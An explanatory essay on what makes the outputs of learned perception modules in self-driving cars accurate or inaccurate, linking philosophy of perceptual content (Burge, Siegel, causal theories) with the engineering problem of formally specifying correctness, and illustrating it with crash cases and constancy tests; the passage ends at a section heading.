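# Accuracy and misrepresentation in learned perception modules, and how their correctness can be specified

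## What a learned perception module does and how its output can be wrong

A perception module is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into descriptions that other parts of the machine can use. In a self-driving car, it takes in camera images, radar returns or laser scans and outputs descriptions such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" or "0.3 metres left of the lane centre". The module is usually a neural network trained on examples rather than programmed rule by rule. Aircraft, drones and farm robots also use perception modules.

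What makes a learned perception module's output accurate or inaccurate, and how can engineers specify in advance, precisely enough to check, which outputs count as correct? Philosophers of perception have long studied accuracy, mostly in people and animals. Specification is an engineering problem that belongs mainly to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. The two questions are connected because requiring an output to match the world assumes that the output describes the world in some definite way.

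### From the scene to the brakes

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a vehicle that steers by camera into four components. A sensor records the surroundings. The perception component turns each image into an estimate of the vehicle's state, such as its position on the road. A controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics (the physics of the moving vehicle) determine where that command takes the vehicle. The camera then records an image from the new position, and the cycle repeats.

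Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, put the same loop into one line:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x(t) is the true state at time t (position, speed, distance to the car in front), e stands for conditions such as fog or low sun, h for everything between the world and the perceptual output, g for the controller and f for the dynamics. In the paper, h includes both the camera and the network, whereas "perception module" in the narrower sense covers only the trained network. The controller g receives the output of h, never x itself. Because that output helps determine the next state, an error at one moment changes what the camera records a moment later. The paper compares h with an imaginary perfect observer, h*, which gets the relevant facts directly from the true state.

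Two simple modules serve as examples throughout. One is a detector that draws boxes labelled "pedestrian" on camera images. *The missing link* (2021), which is about how to argue that perception components are safe, treats object detection as a function from camera images to sets of boxes, and a trained network as an approximation of that function. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, describes an emergency-braking system in which a network of this kind feeds a controller meant to brake when an obstacle is close.

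The other module, a lane estimator, returns a single number, the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane (the cross-track error). Miao and colleagues count the vehicle as unsafe once the true distance reaches half the lane's width. In their simulations, rain and fog increase the errors in such estimates, and in one scene the detector that runs alongside the lane network fails to detect a vehicle.

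Engineers train both modules in the same way. They collect m inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and pair each with the output they want, y₁, y₂ and so on. People usually draw the boxes for a detector; for a lane estimator the reference value can come from a measuring instrument or a simulator. Engineers call these reference values "ground truth", although a human label can itself be mistaken. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty for each mismatch, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights w to make the average penalty small. In the notation of Seshia and colleagues the quantity to minimise is

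L(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ( w, (xᵢ, yᵢ) ) + λR(w)

where the last term favours simpler networks. No street and no pedestrian appears in this formula, only stored images and stored answers. The world comes in through whoever or whatever produced the answers. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, draw the resulting contrast: during development human labellers interpret the recorded data, while in operation the trained model works alone, on scenes that no labeller has gone through.

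### Illusion, hallucination and content

The established terms for perceptual error come from the study of conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) calls an experience veridical when someone perceives an object for what it is, as when she sees a snow-covered churchyard as a snow-covered churchyard. In an illusion, she sees a real object, but it looks different from how it is, as when a white wall looks yellow under a yellow lamp. In a hallucination, it seems to her exactly as if she were seeing the churchyard, but no churchyard is there. Neither error requires her to be fooled, since the wall still looks yellow even if she knows about the lamp.

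A detector's errors correspond only roughly to these categories. A "pedestrian" box around a shop mannequin is something like an illusion, since the detector responded to a real object but misclassified it. A box over empty tarmac is more like a hallucination. But a missed pedestrian, probably the error that engineers fear most, fits neither category, just as a man who overlooks a friend in a crowd is having neither an illusion nor a hallucination.

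The definitions also concern phenomenal states, which are states there is something it is like to be in, such as seeing red or feeling pain. A lane estimator presumably has no such states, so we need either to define error for it without appealing to them or to show that this can't be done.

The notion of content looks more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. In the newspaper sense, a state's content is what it represents as being so. One influential view defines this content by accuracy conditions, which are the ways the world must be for the state to be accurate. Suppose you look into a mirror without knowing it and seem to see a red fish in front of you, when the fish is really behind you. Your experience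 is accurate only if there is a red fish in front of you. There isn't one, so the experience misrepresents the scene. In general, a state misrepresents when the world does not satisfy its content.

The same entry points out that something can mislead without being inaccurate. Your neighbour's car in her driveway may mislead you into thinking that she is at home, but the car has no accuracy condition, so the mistake is yours. Similarly, when a module's output misleads a controller or an engineer, that does not show that the output misrepresented anything. The output might be a false report, or it might be like the car, merely an effect of the scene from which the controller or engineer drew a wrong conclusion. Philosophers disagree about what would make it one or the other.

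If the output does have content, then the accuracy condition for "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" is fairly easy to state, except for how close to 12 metres the true distance must be. Czarnecki and Salay describe accuracy as the closeness of the estimated state to the true state. They add that measurement specialists have largely replaced the concept with estimates of uncertainty, because the true value of a quantity is generally unknown. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims to have checked accuracy, but a weaker reason to drop the concept, since an output can be close to the true distance whether or not anyone has measured it.

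### Five complaints about one box

Suppose the detector draws a box on an image and outputs "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", and someone says this is wrong. They could mean any of the following.

- The output differs from the label. The person who marked up that image drew no box there. Benchmark accuracy, the share of a module's outputs that match the reference labels of a test set, measures this and nothing else.
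- The output differs from the world. What stands 12 metres ahead is a mannequin outside a clothes shop. Only this objection accuses the output of misrepresentation.
- The module failed at its function. It is there so that the car can drive safely among people, and it has just made the car brake for a dummy.
- The error caused harm, because the driver behind could not stop in time.
- The module broke down. In this version there is no box to argue about: the software hung and returned nothing for that image.

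A breakdown differs from an empty result, though the two are easy to confuse. When a working detector returns an empty set of boxes, the controller treats the road as clear of pedestrians, and engineers can reasonably read the output as a claim that it is clear, which may be false. A hung program produces no output to read this way, but if the controller treats the missing output as an empty set, the breakdown has the same effect as a false report. Car makers' safety standards draw a similar distinction. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while a companion standard, then still in development, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those due to the limits of sensors and algorithms. The mannequin case belongs under the companion standard because every part of the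 detector worked as its engineers built it.

The lane estimator can be inaccurate and still do its job. Suppose it always reports a position 10 centimetres to the right of the true one. A controller that steers until the reported distance is zero will hold the car 10 centimetres left of centre. Every report is inaccurate when judged to the centimetre, but in a lane 3.6 metres wide the car never comes near the edge. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that an animal can even do better with an internal predator alarm that is systematically inaccurate, because fleeing from nothing is much less harmful than failing to flee.

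An output can also be useless without being clearly false, as happened in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an Uber automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). In those seconds the software switched its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it "never classified her as a pedestrian", in the investigators' words (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). "Vehicle" was plainly inaccurate, while "unknown object" was not clearly inaccurate, since she was an object and the software had not identified her, but it was no more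 useful to the car. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) attributes the failure to the lack of a single consistent class, without which the vehicle could not predict her path. The investigators also found that the system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, a fault that inspecting individual outputs would not have revealed.

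Harm can also occur with no evident error in perception. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the system detected the child as soon as the child came into view (HotHardware, *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*) and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). Waymo is an interested party, and federal regulators opened an investigation. But if its account is right, the perception output was accurate and on time, and the open question is whether 17 miles per hour was a sensible speed outside a school at drop-off.

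Failures that cause no harm are more common. The IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a notice from an American insurers' research institute, warns that clothing meant to make people easier for drivers to see may hide them from some automatic braking systems. A system that cannot detect a road worker in a reflective vest is failing at its function even when nobody gets hurt.

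### Why nobody can write the rule in pixels

Programmers normally start from a specification. A routine that sorts a list can be specified in one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. A specification for a pedestrian detector would define which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has managed to write one. Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" for any task that mimics human perception.

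It is hard to specify when a person detector is correct because we lack a property of the pixel array that corresponds to the presence of a person. The number of possible images is not the obstacle. For a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, that number has more than 24,000 digits, but there are infinitely many lists to sort, and one sentence specifies the correct result for all of them.

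Salay and Czarnecki show how hard it is to define a pedestrian by rules. One rule is that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing, is a pedestrian. This works fairly well as a sufficient condition, but it misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is behind a sign. Another rule is that every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. This doesn't exclude the wheelchair user, but it doesn't exclude litter bins either. The two rules don't settle whether something that meets only the second is a pedestrian. The first rule is also hard to apply because it is defined in terms of legs and heads, while a camera outputs numbers. Someone would have to specify which pixel arrays show a leg, which is the same problem as specifying which ones show a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They still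 think partial rules are worth having as checks on a trained network.

A life-size photograph of a man on the back of a van can give a camera the same array as a man standing in the road. Any rule that uses only the array, however sophisticated, must return the same answer for both, and that answer will be false for one of them. This is a problem for the definition in *The missing link*, where the "ground truth" of a perception task is a function of the sensor input. The perfect observer of Miao and colleagues takes the true state of the world as its input, so it can distinguish the man from the photograph.

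Salay and Czarnecki say that engineers train on examples because they cannot program from a specification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) treats the pedestrians in a training set as the engineers' specification of the concept "pedestrian". *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also calls training data an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one. Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set can serve as a specification, because it covers only some of the possibly infinite cases that a specification covers, and may not even be typical of the rest. They estimate that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighted by how strongly it recommends them, remain usable, even if engineers can interpret the program.

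Practitioners report the same trouble. In interviews by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), reported in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, they had difficulty specifying requirements up front and often relied on driving scenarios and descriptions of the system's operating conditions. Even if everyone agreed on what a pedestrian is, a specification would still need to define which objects the classifier must get right, such as every object within range of the laser scanner or every object at least a certain number of pixels across. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* calls this the most basic question, and labelled images don't answer it, however many there are.

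Mitra and colleagues remark that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by the colour density of pixels, but easy to require that the lane estimate stay close to the car's true distance from the lane centre. This requirement compares the output with the road rather than the image, and the specifications known as perception contracts build on that comparison. The same approach can be tried with the detector, by requiring a box wherever there is a pedestrian. This avoids describing pedestrians in pixels, but it still requires a definition of who counts as one. Czarnecki and Salay offer "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". The definition includes the wheelchair user, but it leaves some doubt about a person standing on the kerb and about to step off, whom a careful driver would watch especially closely.

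## Accuracy conditions and what separates perception from sensing

The output "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" can be a false report only if it has an accuracy condition of its own. Otherwise, it is just an effect of the scene that can mislead someone. Representationalism is the view that perceptual states have accuracy conditions, and so have content in the way a newspaper story does, rather than the way a bucket of water does. Siegel defends this view for all visual experiences in *The Contents of Visual Experience*. Her arguments concern conscious perceivers, and not all of them apply to a detector.

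### From being misled to being inaccurate

The simplest argument for representationalism starts from the fact that the senses can mislead.

1. Experiences sometimes mislead people, as in the case of the red fish in the mirror.
2. In some of these cases the experience itself is inaccurate, and not just the belief she forms.
3. Anything that can be accurate or inaccurate has conditions under which it would be accurate.
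4. So some experiences have accuracy conditions.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, since the neighbour's car in the driveway misleads without being inaccurate. Siegel fills the gap by pointing out that people easily sort experiences by accuracy once they have a description of the experience and the scene. If a blue fish looks blue but seems to be slightly to the right of where it is, the experience is partly accurate. If a sandwich is just as it looks, the experience is accurate, and if you hallucinate an airport while sitting at home, the experience is inaccurate. She argues that the best explanation of this sorting, which nobody applies to parked cars, is that experiences really are accurate or inaccurate.

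Someone who knows about the mirror doesn't believe there is a fish in front of her, but it still looks as if there is one. This is an objection to the view of some philosophers, Charles Travis among them, that the error lies in what the person makes of the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to the theory that having an experience is simply acquiring a belief.

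Siegel notes that Step 3, though it looks trivial, could be true but useless. All blue things meet the same condition, being blue. If all accurate experiences likewise met just one condition, being accurate, they would all have the same content. She answers that accuracy is always relative to something. A map is accurate of a particular area, so accurate maps of two towns have different accuracy conditions, and an experience is normally accurate or inaccurate of the situation in which the person has it. Siegel still finds a flaw in this form of the argument and replaces it with one that starts from the properties things appear to have.

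People sort a detector's outputs into accurate and inaccurate at least as easily as they sort experiences, but this may be because the outputs contain English words that engineers chose. If the engineers replaced "pedestrian" with "class 14", people could not sort the outputs until someone told them what the label meant. So our readiness to call an output wrong may show only that it has derived content, the content a thing has because people interpret it in a certain way.

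A state also needs more than a content to be accurate or inaccurate. As Siegel notes, the content of a hope that winter will end soon can be true or false, but the hope itself is neither. A belief can itself be true or false, and she thinks experiences resemble beliefs in this respect. A module might, like the hope, produce states that aren't accurate or inaccurate, such as the command "brake", which can be appropriate or inappropriate but doesn't describe anything.

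### Which object, which properties, how finely

Even if the output describes something, the words "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" leave open which object it is about, and that is part of the accuracy condition. Suppose another red fish is behind the mirror, exactly where the reflected one seems to be. The person's experience is accurate if it represents only that some red fish is there, but inaccurate if it is about the fish whose reflection she sees, because that fish is behind her. The same problem arises for a detector when a shop window reflects a man on the opposite pavement while another man stands unnoticed behind the glass, 12 metres from the car.

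Siegel discusses a more extreme case, in which you hallucinate a scene and, by coincidence, the scene in front of you is exactly like that. She calls the experience weakly veridical, since it matches the situation, but not strongly veridical, since it isn't accurate of anything you see. For a detector, imagine that glare on a wet windscreen triggers a box exactly where a pedestrian in dark clothes is standing, though the pedestrian left no usable trace in the image. A benchmark counts the box as correct because it overlaps the label, and on Siegel's account it is weakly veridical. According to the review of Tyler Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher holds that an accurate perception must also be an effect of the thing perceived. The difference matters to an engineer because if the pedestrian steps aside in the next frame, the box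 stays with the glare. An engineer can't discover this by scoring one image, but can by moving the pedestrian in a simulator while leaving the glare unchanged.

Sometimes the right object causes the output but the right property doesn't. Siegel imagines a woman, Simone, to whom green things always look yellow. While she looks at a green cube, someone stimulates her brain, and the cube happens to look green. She sees the cube, and its apparent colour is correct, but its greenness isn't the cause. A distance estimator can be right in the same way when two faults cancel. Suppose it assumes that everyone is 1.7 metres tall. A child of 1.2 metres, standing 12 metres away, then looks like an adult at 17 metres. If a calibration fault also shrinks every distance by 30 per cent, the module reports 11.9 metres, which is almost exactly right, but it would report a distance 30 per cent too short for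 an adult who is 1.7 metres tall.

The accuracy condition must also specify which properties the output attributes. Siegel divides an experience's content into parts, so an experience of a ball can be right about its location and wrong about its colour. Similarly, the box around the shop mannequin is right about distance and wrong about category. She also treats accuracy as freedom from error, so leaving something out does not make an experience inaccurate. A missed pedestrian is therefore an inaccuracy only if the set of boxes represents that there are no other pedestrians. An engineer who wants to count misses as errors has to include that claim when defining what the output means.

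Finally, whether "12 metres" is accurate depends on how precisely it specifies the distance. Siegel separates accuracy from acuity, the fineness of detail. Someone who can't tell a distant Q from an O may have an experience that misrepresents the letter, or one that leaves open whether it has a tail. If the pedestrian is really 12.4 metres away, "12 to the nearest metre" is accurate and "12.0" is not. The number format doesn't show how precise the estimate is, because software can print six decimal places whether or not the camera supports that precision.

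### Burge's line between sensing and perceiving

The accuracy conditions discussed so far might all come from us. Burge's book is about which sensory states have them in their own right. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, call the book the most sustained and sophisticated defence of the representationalist view, but reject its central argument.

Burge distinguishes perceiving from sensing. A sensing state registers information, which means that it varies reliably with the stimulation and that this variation is useful to the organism. An amoeba senses light in this way. A perceptual state also picks out a particular item in the surroundings and attributes a property to it, such as being round or nearby. In *Perception*, Burge also separates perceptual representation from the kind of representation that information theory explains. He accepts that anatomy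 runs continuously from the amoeba to the human eye, but he thinks sensing and perceiving need different kinds of explanation.

His argument begins with a problem that every camera shares with the eye. The height of an object's image depends on the ratio of its real height to its distance, so a 1.8-metre man at 12 metres and a 90-centimetre cut-out at 6 metres produce images of the same height. Light is ambiguous in the same way. In simplified form,

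L = E × R

where L is the light that reaches the eye from a surface, E the light that falls on the surface, and R the fraction the surface reflects. White paper that reflects 90 per cent of 100 units sends out 90 units. So does a grey card that reflects 30 per cent of 300 units. The stimulation at the sensor (the proximal stimulation) doesn't determine what is out in the environment (the distal cause).

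People nevertheless see the paper as white and the card as grey under a wide range of lights. Psychologists call such abilities perceptual constancies, because the size, shape or colour that someone sees stays much the same while the stimulation changes. Burge takes constancies to be sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. He attributes them to "formation principles", regular patterns of processing that favour the causes most common in the creature's environment. The visual system does not represent these principles, any more than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. When an uncommon cause produces the stimulation, the same processing gives the wrong answer. Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that this is how Burge accounts for misrepresentation.

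Burge then argues that perceptual states really have accuracy conditions, because vision science can't explain those states without them. Ganson and colleagues illustrate this with the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's theory of lightness. Ratios between the light from different surfaces show which surface is lighter than which, but not whether any of them is white. Gilchrist proposes that the visual system treats the surface sending out the most light as white and scales the others to it. This rule explains why people usually see shades correctly. It also predicts that if the lightest surface in a scene is grey, it will wrongly look white. Explaining both the successes and the errors this way requires states that can be right or wrong about surfaces. Biologists, by contrast, can explain the amoeba's behaviour by light and chemistry alone.

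### Does vision science need accuracy?

Ganson and colleagues accept Burge's method of looking to successful science but dispute what he finds there. They present cases in which constancies, assumptions about the environment and perception do not all occur together.

Seeing distance is one. When you look at a nearby point, your eyes turn inward. For a point straight ahead, its distance is

d = s / (2 tan(v/2))

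where s is the space between the eyes and v the angle between the lines of sight. With eyes 6.5 centimetres apart and an angle of 3.7 degrees, d is about 1 metre. Burge treats this as one of the simplest constancies. Ganson and colleagues object that the angles and some geometry suffice, so the visual system needs no assumption about which causes are common. Burge answers that the geometry doesn't determine that any object is at that point. That is true, they say, but it leaves the distance to the point fully determined. They also deny that psychologists recognise a "distance constancy". If any stability under changing stimulation counted, tasting juniper in a slightly diluted gin would count too, and Burge regards human smell and similar senses as mere sensing.

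The fruit fly poses a similar problem. It turns in the direction the scene moves. Since its own turning also shifts the image, each turn would trigger a turn back unless the fly could distinguish the two kinds of movement. It can plausibly do this with its own motor signals, which again requires calculation but no guess about the environment. Burge seems inclined to say that such cases are not genuine constancy, a move that Ganson and colleagues consider ad hoc.

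Their other objection is about what content explains. They follow the philosopher Fred Dretske, who compared inflexible behaviour with learned behaviour. A rat that has found food near white walls goes to white walls, and would stop if food were no longer there, so what the sight of white indicates helps explain what the rat does. An instinctive response would continue even if its trigger came to indicate something else. So if a state produced by a constancy mechanism sets off an instinctive response, the state's content doesn't help explain the behaviour. Burge has a fair answer, which is his claim that vision science explains how accurate and inaccurate states arise from stimulation, a different task from explaining what an animal does next. The objection is stronger against his further claim that the psychological begins with constancies.

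The stimulation may also be less ambiguous than Burge assumes. When the light on a scene changes, the ratios between the retinal cones' responses to different surfaces can stay nearly the same. A visual system might pick up colour relations from these ratios without assuming anything about the light. But the ratios give only relations, and the purpose of Gilchrist's rule is to get from relations to a definite shade. The objection therefore weakens Burge's case for relational colour more than his case for colour as people ordinarily see it.

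In *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, Springle (2019) argues that the constancies do not show that vision has the function of describing the world accurately, because getting real size right at a distance probably depends on judgement. How constant people's reports are depends on the question. When asked about the projected shape, people give something close to it. When asked how an object looks, they often give an answer between the projected and the real value, which psychologists call underconstancy. When asked what the object is really like, they get it right or overshoot. In work that Springle cites, both adults and children reported that objects beyond about 3 metres look smaller with distance. Children who could not yet reason about the effects of distance gave the same answers whether they were asked about apparent or real size.

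Underconstancy alone is weak evidence for this, because an estimate that is 20 per cent too small is still an estimate, and calling it too small presupposes an accuracy condition. Springle argues more convincingly that scientists may be able to describe the same facts without presupposing one. Frogs, for instance, respond to an object's real size rather than the size of its image, and Burge counts them as perceivers. Yet neuroscientists who study how frogs catch prey seldom speak of error in what the frog's nerve cells represent, and speak instead of whether a response is appropriate. Springle therefore suggests that perceptual states work more like instructions, which succeed when following them would meet the creature's needs. Her engineering example is a surveillance system that steers a camera to follow someone without identifying what it is following.

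Adams and Maher grant that underconstancy doesn't by itself undermine Burge's view. They object that a constancy mechanism can't respond to its own mistakes. In their view, a constancy mechanism by itself is answerable to accuracy only in the way that a window "should be shut", where someone else has to shut it. This requirement may be too demanding if we apply it to the visual system alone. Nobody's visual system corrects the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, yet most people would still call the experience inaccurate. Adams and Maher could answer that the relevant system is a larger one, either the person or a community that corrects its members.

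### A thermostat, a light meter and a detector

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and the strip's temperature follows that of the surrounding air. If sunlight falls on the strip, the furnace stays off even when the room is cold. The physics of the strip explains everything the thermostat does, even if we call this an error. The thermostat fails Burge's test because it does not track anything stable across changes in stimulation.

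A light meter pointed at the white paper and the grey card above reads 90 both times. It tracks L and can't separate E from R, so it fails too. If a second sensor measures the light falling on the surface, the device can divide the first reading by the second. It then returns 0.9 for the paper and 0.3 for the card, even when the lamps change. This is a kind of lightness constancy, but like the fly, the device relies on a further measurement and makes no assumption about what surfaces are usually like. If constancy is enough for perception, a division circuit perceives. Burge would probably call this computation without representation, his phrase for similar cases, but that would mean constancy alone is not his criterion.

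A detector with a single camera is a better candidate for perception. It has to assign the same category to a person near or far, at noon or at dusk, and different scenes could produce the same image. Training makes it favour the scenes that were common in its examples. When it classifies a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a van as a pedestrian, the error fits the pattern Burge describes, in which processing suited to normal conditions runs in abnormal ones.

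Burge's full theory requires more than this. Adams and Maher report that he requires a biologically evolved function, which no detector has, so a defender of detectors would have to argue that training can supply a substitute. Burge also holds that perceptual systems represent only a narrow range of properties, such as shape, colour and motion, and that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further capacities. He would therefore accept "12 metres ahead" as perceptual content more readily than "pedestrian". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this range is too narrow, because perceivers can learn to perceive new kinds of things. By Adams and Maher's standard, a deployed detector with fixed weights also looks like the window, since engineers correct it from outside.

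### Constancy in trained networks

Experiments can test whether a particular network has constancies. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) cites a 2017 finding that convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, lacked viewpoint invariance, meaning they did not reliably treat an object as the same when the camera angle changed. Engineers can add more viewpoints to the training images, but the paper calls this short-sighted because it treats one symptom of what the networks lack.

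Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*. They tested 155 vision-language models (networks that take in images and text and answer in words) on colour, size and shape constancy, without giving them worked examples. One kind of question was whether a round plate seen at an angle is still round. The methods section lists 253 items (the abstract gives 236): 223 photographs or videos, 25 items from classic psychology experiments and 5 generated images.

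| Constancy | Mean accuracy across models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 72.3% | 17.0 points |
| Colour | 58.8% | 18.5 points |
| Size | 58.4% | 12.3 points |

Scores ranged from below 20 per cent for some small models to above 90 per cent for the best, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A tenfold increase in a model's number of weights was associated with about 12 percentage points more overall accuracy, but size explained only 28 per cent of the variation between models. Newer systems have since replaced the top models, so these scores describe an older generation.

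These scores are indirect evidence about Burge's criterion, because the averages in the table measure correct answers and constancy is stability across changes in stimulation. A model that called the same grey card white under every light would be constant but wrong. A model might also answer that the plate is round because of what its training text says about plates. Sun and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they ask whether the models' stability is genuine invariance to physical change or only a by-product of wide data coverage. A more direct test would vary the lighting on one object whose colour the model could not guess, and record how much the model's answer changed.

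Research on colour constancy networks comes closer to this design. These networks estimate the colour of the light in a scene so that software can remove its tint from the image. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) describes a simulation that lights one scene at two brightness levels with the same colour of light. The correct estimate is the same in both cases, but the estimates were inconsistent. So a network built for constancy can have it under one kind of change and lack it under another. A claim that a lane estimator or a pedestrian detector has constancy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which property stays stable, under which changes, and over what range.

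### Precision instead of accuracy

Burge's critics mostly ask whether perceptual states have accuracy conditions. Prettyman, in *Perceptual Precision*, accepts that they do and asks whether perception succeeds by meeting them. She thinks success lies in precision, meaning how finely a perceiver can discriminate among an object's actual properties, especially those that matter for action.

Her evidence is that human vision seems to be wrong in regular and useful ways. People underestimate distances and overestimate the steepness of hills. In an experiment by Durgin and Gigone (2007), people wearing a head-mounted display saw a virtual hallway whose spotted walls moved past them, both while walking and while standing still. The hallway had to move about 50 centimetres per second faster during walking to look equally fast, so at least one of the two experiences must be inaccurate about speed.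 Yet people were better at telling speeds apart while walking when the speeds were close to those that walking normally produces. Subtracting part of the expected motion seems to make the remaining differences stand out.

Critics of such studies suspect that the distortion is in people's judgements rather than in what they see. Prettyman replies that tasks that don't require verbal estimates show similar distortions of slant, and that people notice some of these effects. Her reply is reasonable for slant but doesn't settle every case. If she is right, an illusion is a failure to discriminate, so the slowed hallway is not an illusion. The Müller-Lyer figure still is, because it makes people worse at comparing the lines.

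A lane estimator can easily be precise without being accurate. An estimator that always reports a position 10 centimetres too far to the right is inaccurate, but it distinguishes positions as finely as an unbiased one. Distorting the output scale can even improve precision when the output is coarse. Suppose an estimator has 256 possible output values for a lane 3.6 metres wide. If the values are evenly spaced, they are 1.4 centimetres apart. If engineers assign half of them to the middle 90 centimetres, the spacing there shrinks to 0.7 centimetres and the spacing nearer the edges grows to 2.1 centimetres. Nearly all the new outputs are inaccurate if they are still read as evenly spaced, but they support finer steering where the car spends most of its time.

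But a controller built for the uneven scale would convert each value back into the right position, to within one step, so for that controller the outputs are not inaccurate. The same doubt applies to Prettyman's human cases: if whatever uses the visual state already allows for the stretching, it is not obvious that the state misrepresents the hill. Precision also can't replace accuracy for every purpose. A detector that labelled every pedestrian a litter bin and every litter bin a pedestrian would discriminate between them perfectly, but a car that took the labels at face value would brake for litter bins instead of pedestrians.

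## Why correlation with the world does not settle what an output represents

Constancy may be a sign that a detector's output represents something in the surroundings, but it does not determine what. Engineers can decide what it represents for their own purposes by naming class 14 "pedestrian", which gives the output derived content. Philosophers who defend causal theories of content want an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's naming or interpreting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, they start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them.

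The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. On this theory, a "pedestrian" box represents pedestrians because they reliably cause such boxes. An engineer might welcome this theory, since she could find out what an output represents by recording what was in front of the camera each time the output occurred.

### A thousand boxes without an error

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 "pedestrian" boxes, 950 caused by pedestrians and 50 by life-size posters of people. Posters reliably cause these boxes too, so on the simple theory that an output represents whatever reliably causes it, the output means "pedestrian or poster". The theory therefore counts all 1,000 boxes as accurate, including the 50 that we would want to call false.

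This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* quotes his reasoning that correlation favours the wrong answer. Given a box, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.95, and the probability of a pedestrian or a poster is 1. Even if a better detector drew only one box in 1,000 for a poster, "pedestrian or poster" would still fit the record better than "pedestrian", and that box would count as accurate too.

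So if the box is only reliably caused by something in the world, it can mislead someone, as the neighbour's car in her driveway can, but it can't be a false report.

Baker and colleagues make a similar point about information. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for things on her right, yet her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Similarly, if a lane estimator's plus and minus signs are swapped, its output still varies just as closely with the car's position, but the controller steers the car out of its lane.

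### Pedestrian, light or pixels

The simple theory would face a second difficulty even in a city without posters. A pedestrian reflects light, the light produces an array of pixels, and the array produces the box. The box correlates with all three, so the theory gives no reason to say the box represents the person rather than the light or the array. Philosophers call this the distance or distality problem. It matters because a box that only described the array could be accurate even if the road was empty.

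Another use of probability can exclude the posters, by taking an output to represent whichever cause makes it most probable. Suppose the 950 boxes came from 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and the 50 came from 500 encounters with posters. A pedestrian then produces a box with probability 0.95 and a poster with probability 0.10. The probability for "pedestrian or poster" is 0.67, since the 1,500 encounters produced 1,000 boxes. Under this rule, the output represents pedestrians, and the 50 boxes produced by posters are errors.

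Unfortunately, the same rule prefers pixels to pedestrians. Suppose a certain pixel pattern produces a box with probability 0.99, other arrays do so with probability 0.01, and 96 per cent of pedestrians produce the pattern. Then

Pr(box | pedestrian) = 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.01 ≈ 0.95

The pedestrian affects the box only through the pixels, so the result is an average of 0.99 and 0.01 and must be below 0.99. Changing the numbers won't help as long as some pedestrians don't produce the pattern.

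Constancy does not solve this problem. Pedestrians produce countless different arrays, so a box may be better evidence of a pedestrian than of any one array, and an engineer could take the box to represent whatever is most probable given the box. But the network computes the box from the array, so the complete set of arrays that trigger a box correlates with it perfectly. This rule also fails to exclude posters, because "pedestrian or poster" is always at least as probable as "pedestrian".

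Roche and Sober studied eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, two of them equivalent, and 240 combinations. Some can handle the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none can handle both. They discuss three possible replies and think one has some promise. Their result does not rule out theories that add something else, such as a learning period, normal conditions, or a relation between causal laws.

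### Dretske and the end of training

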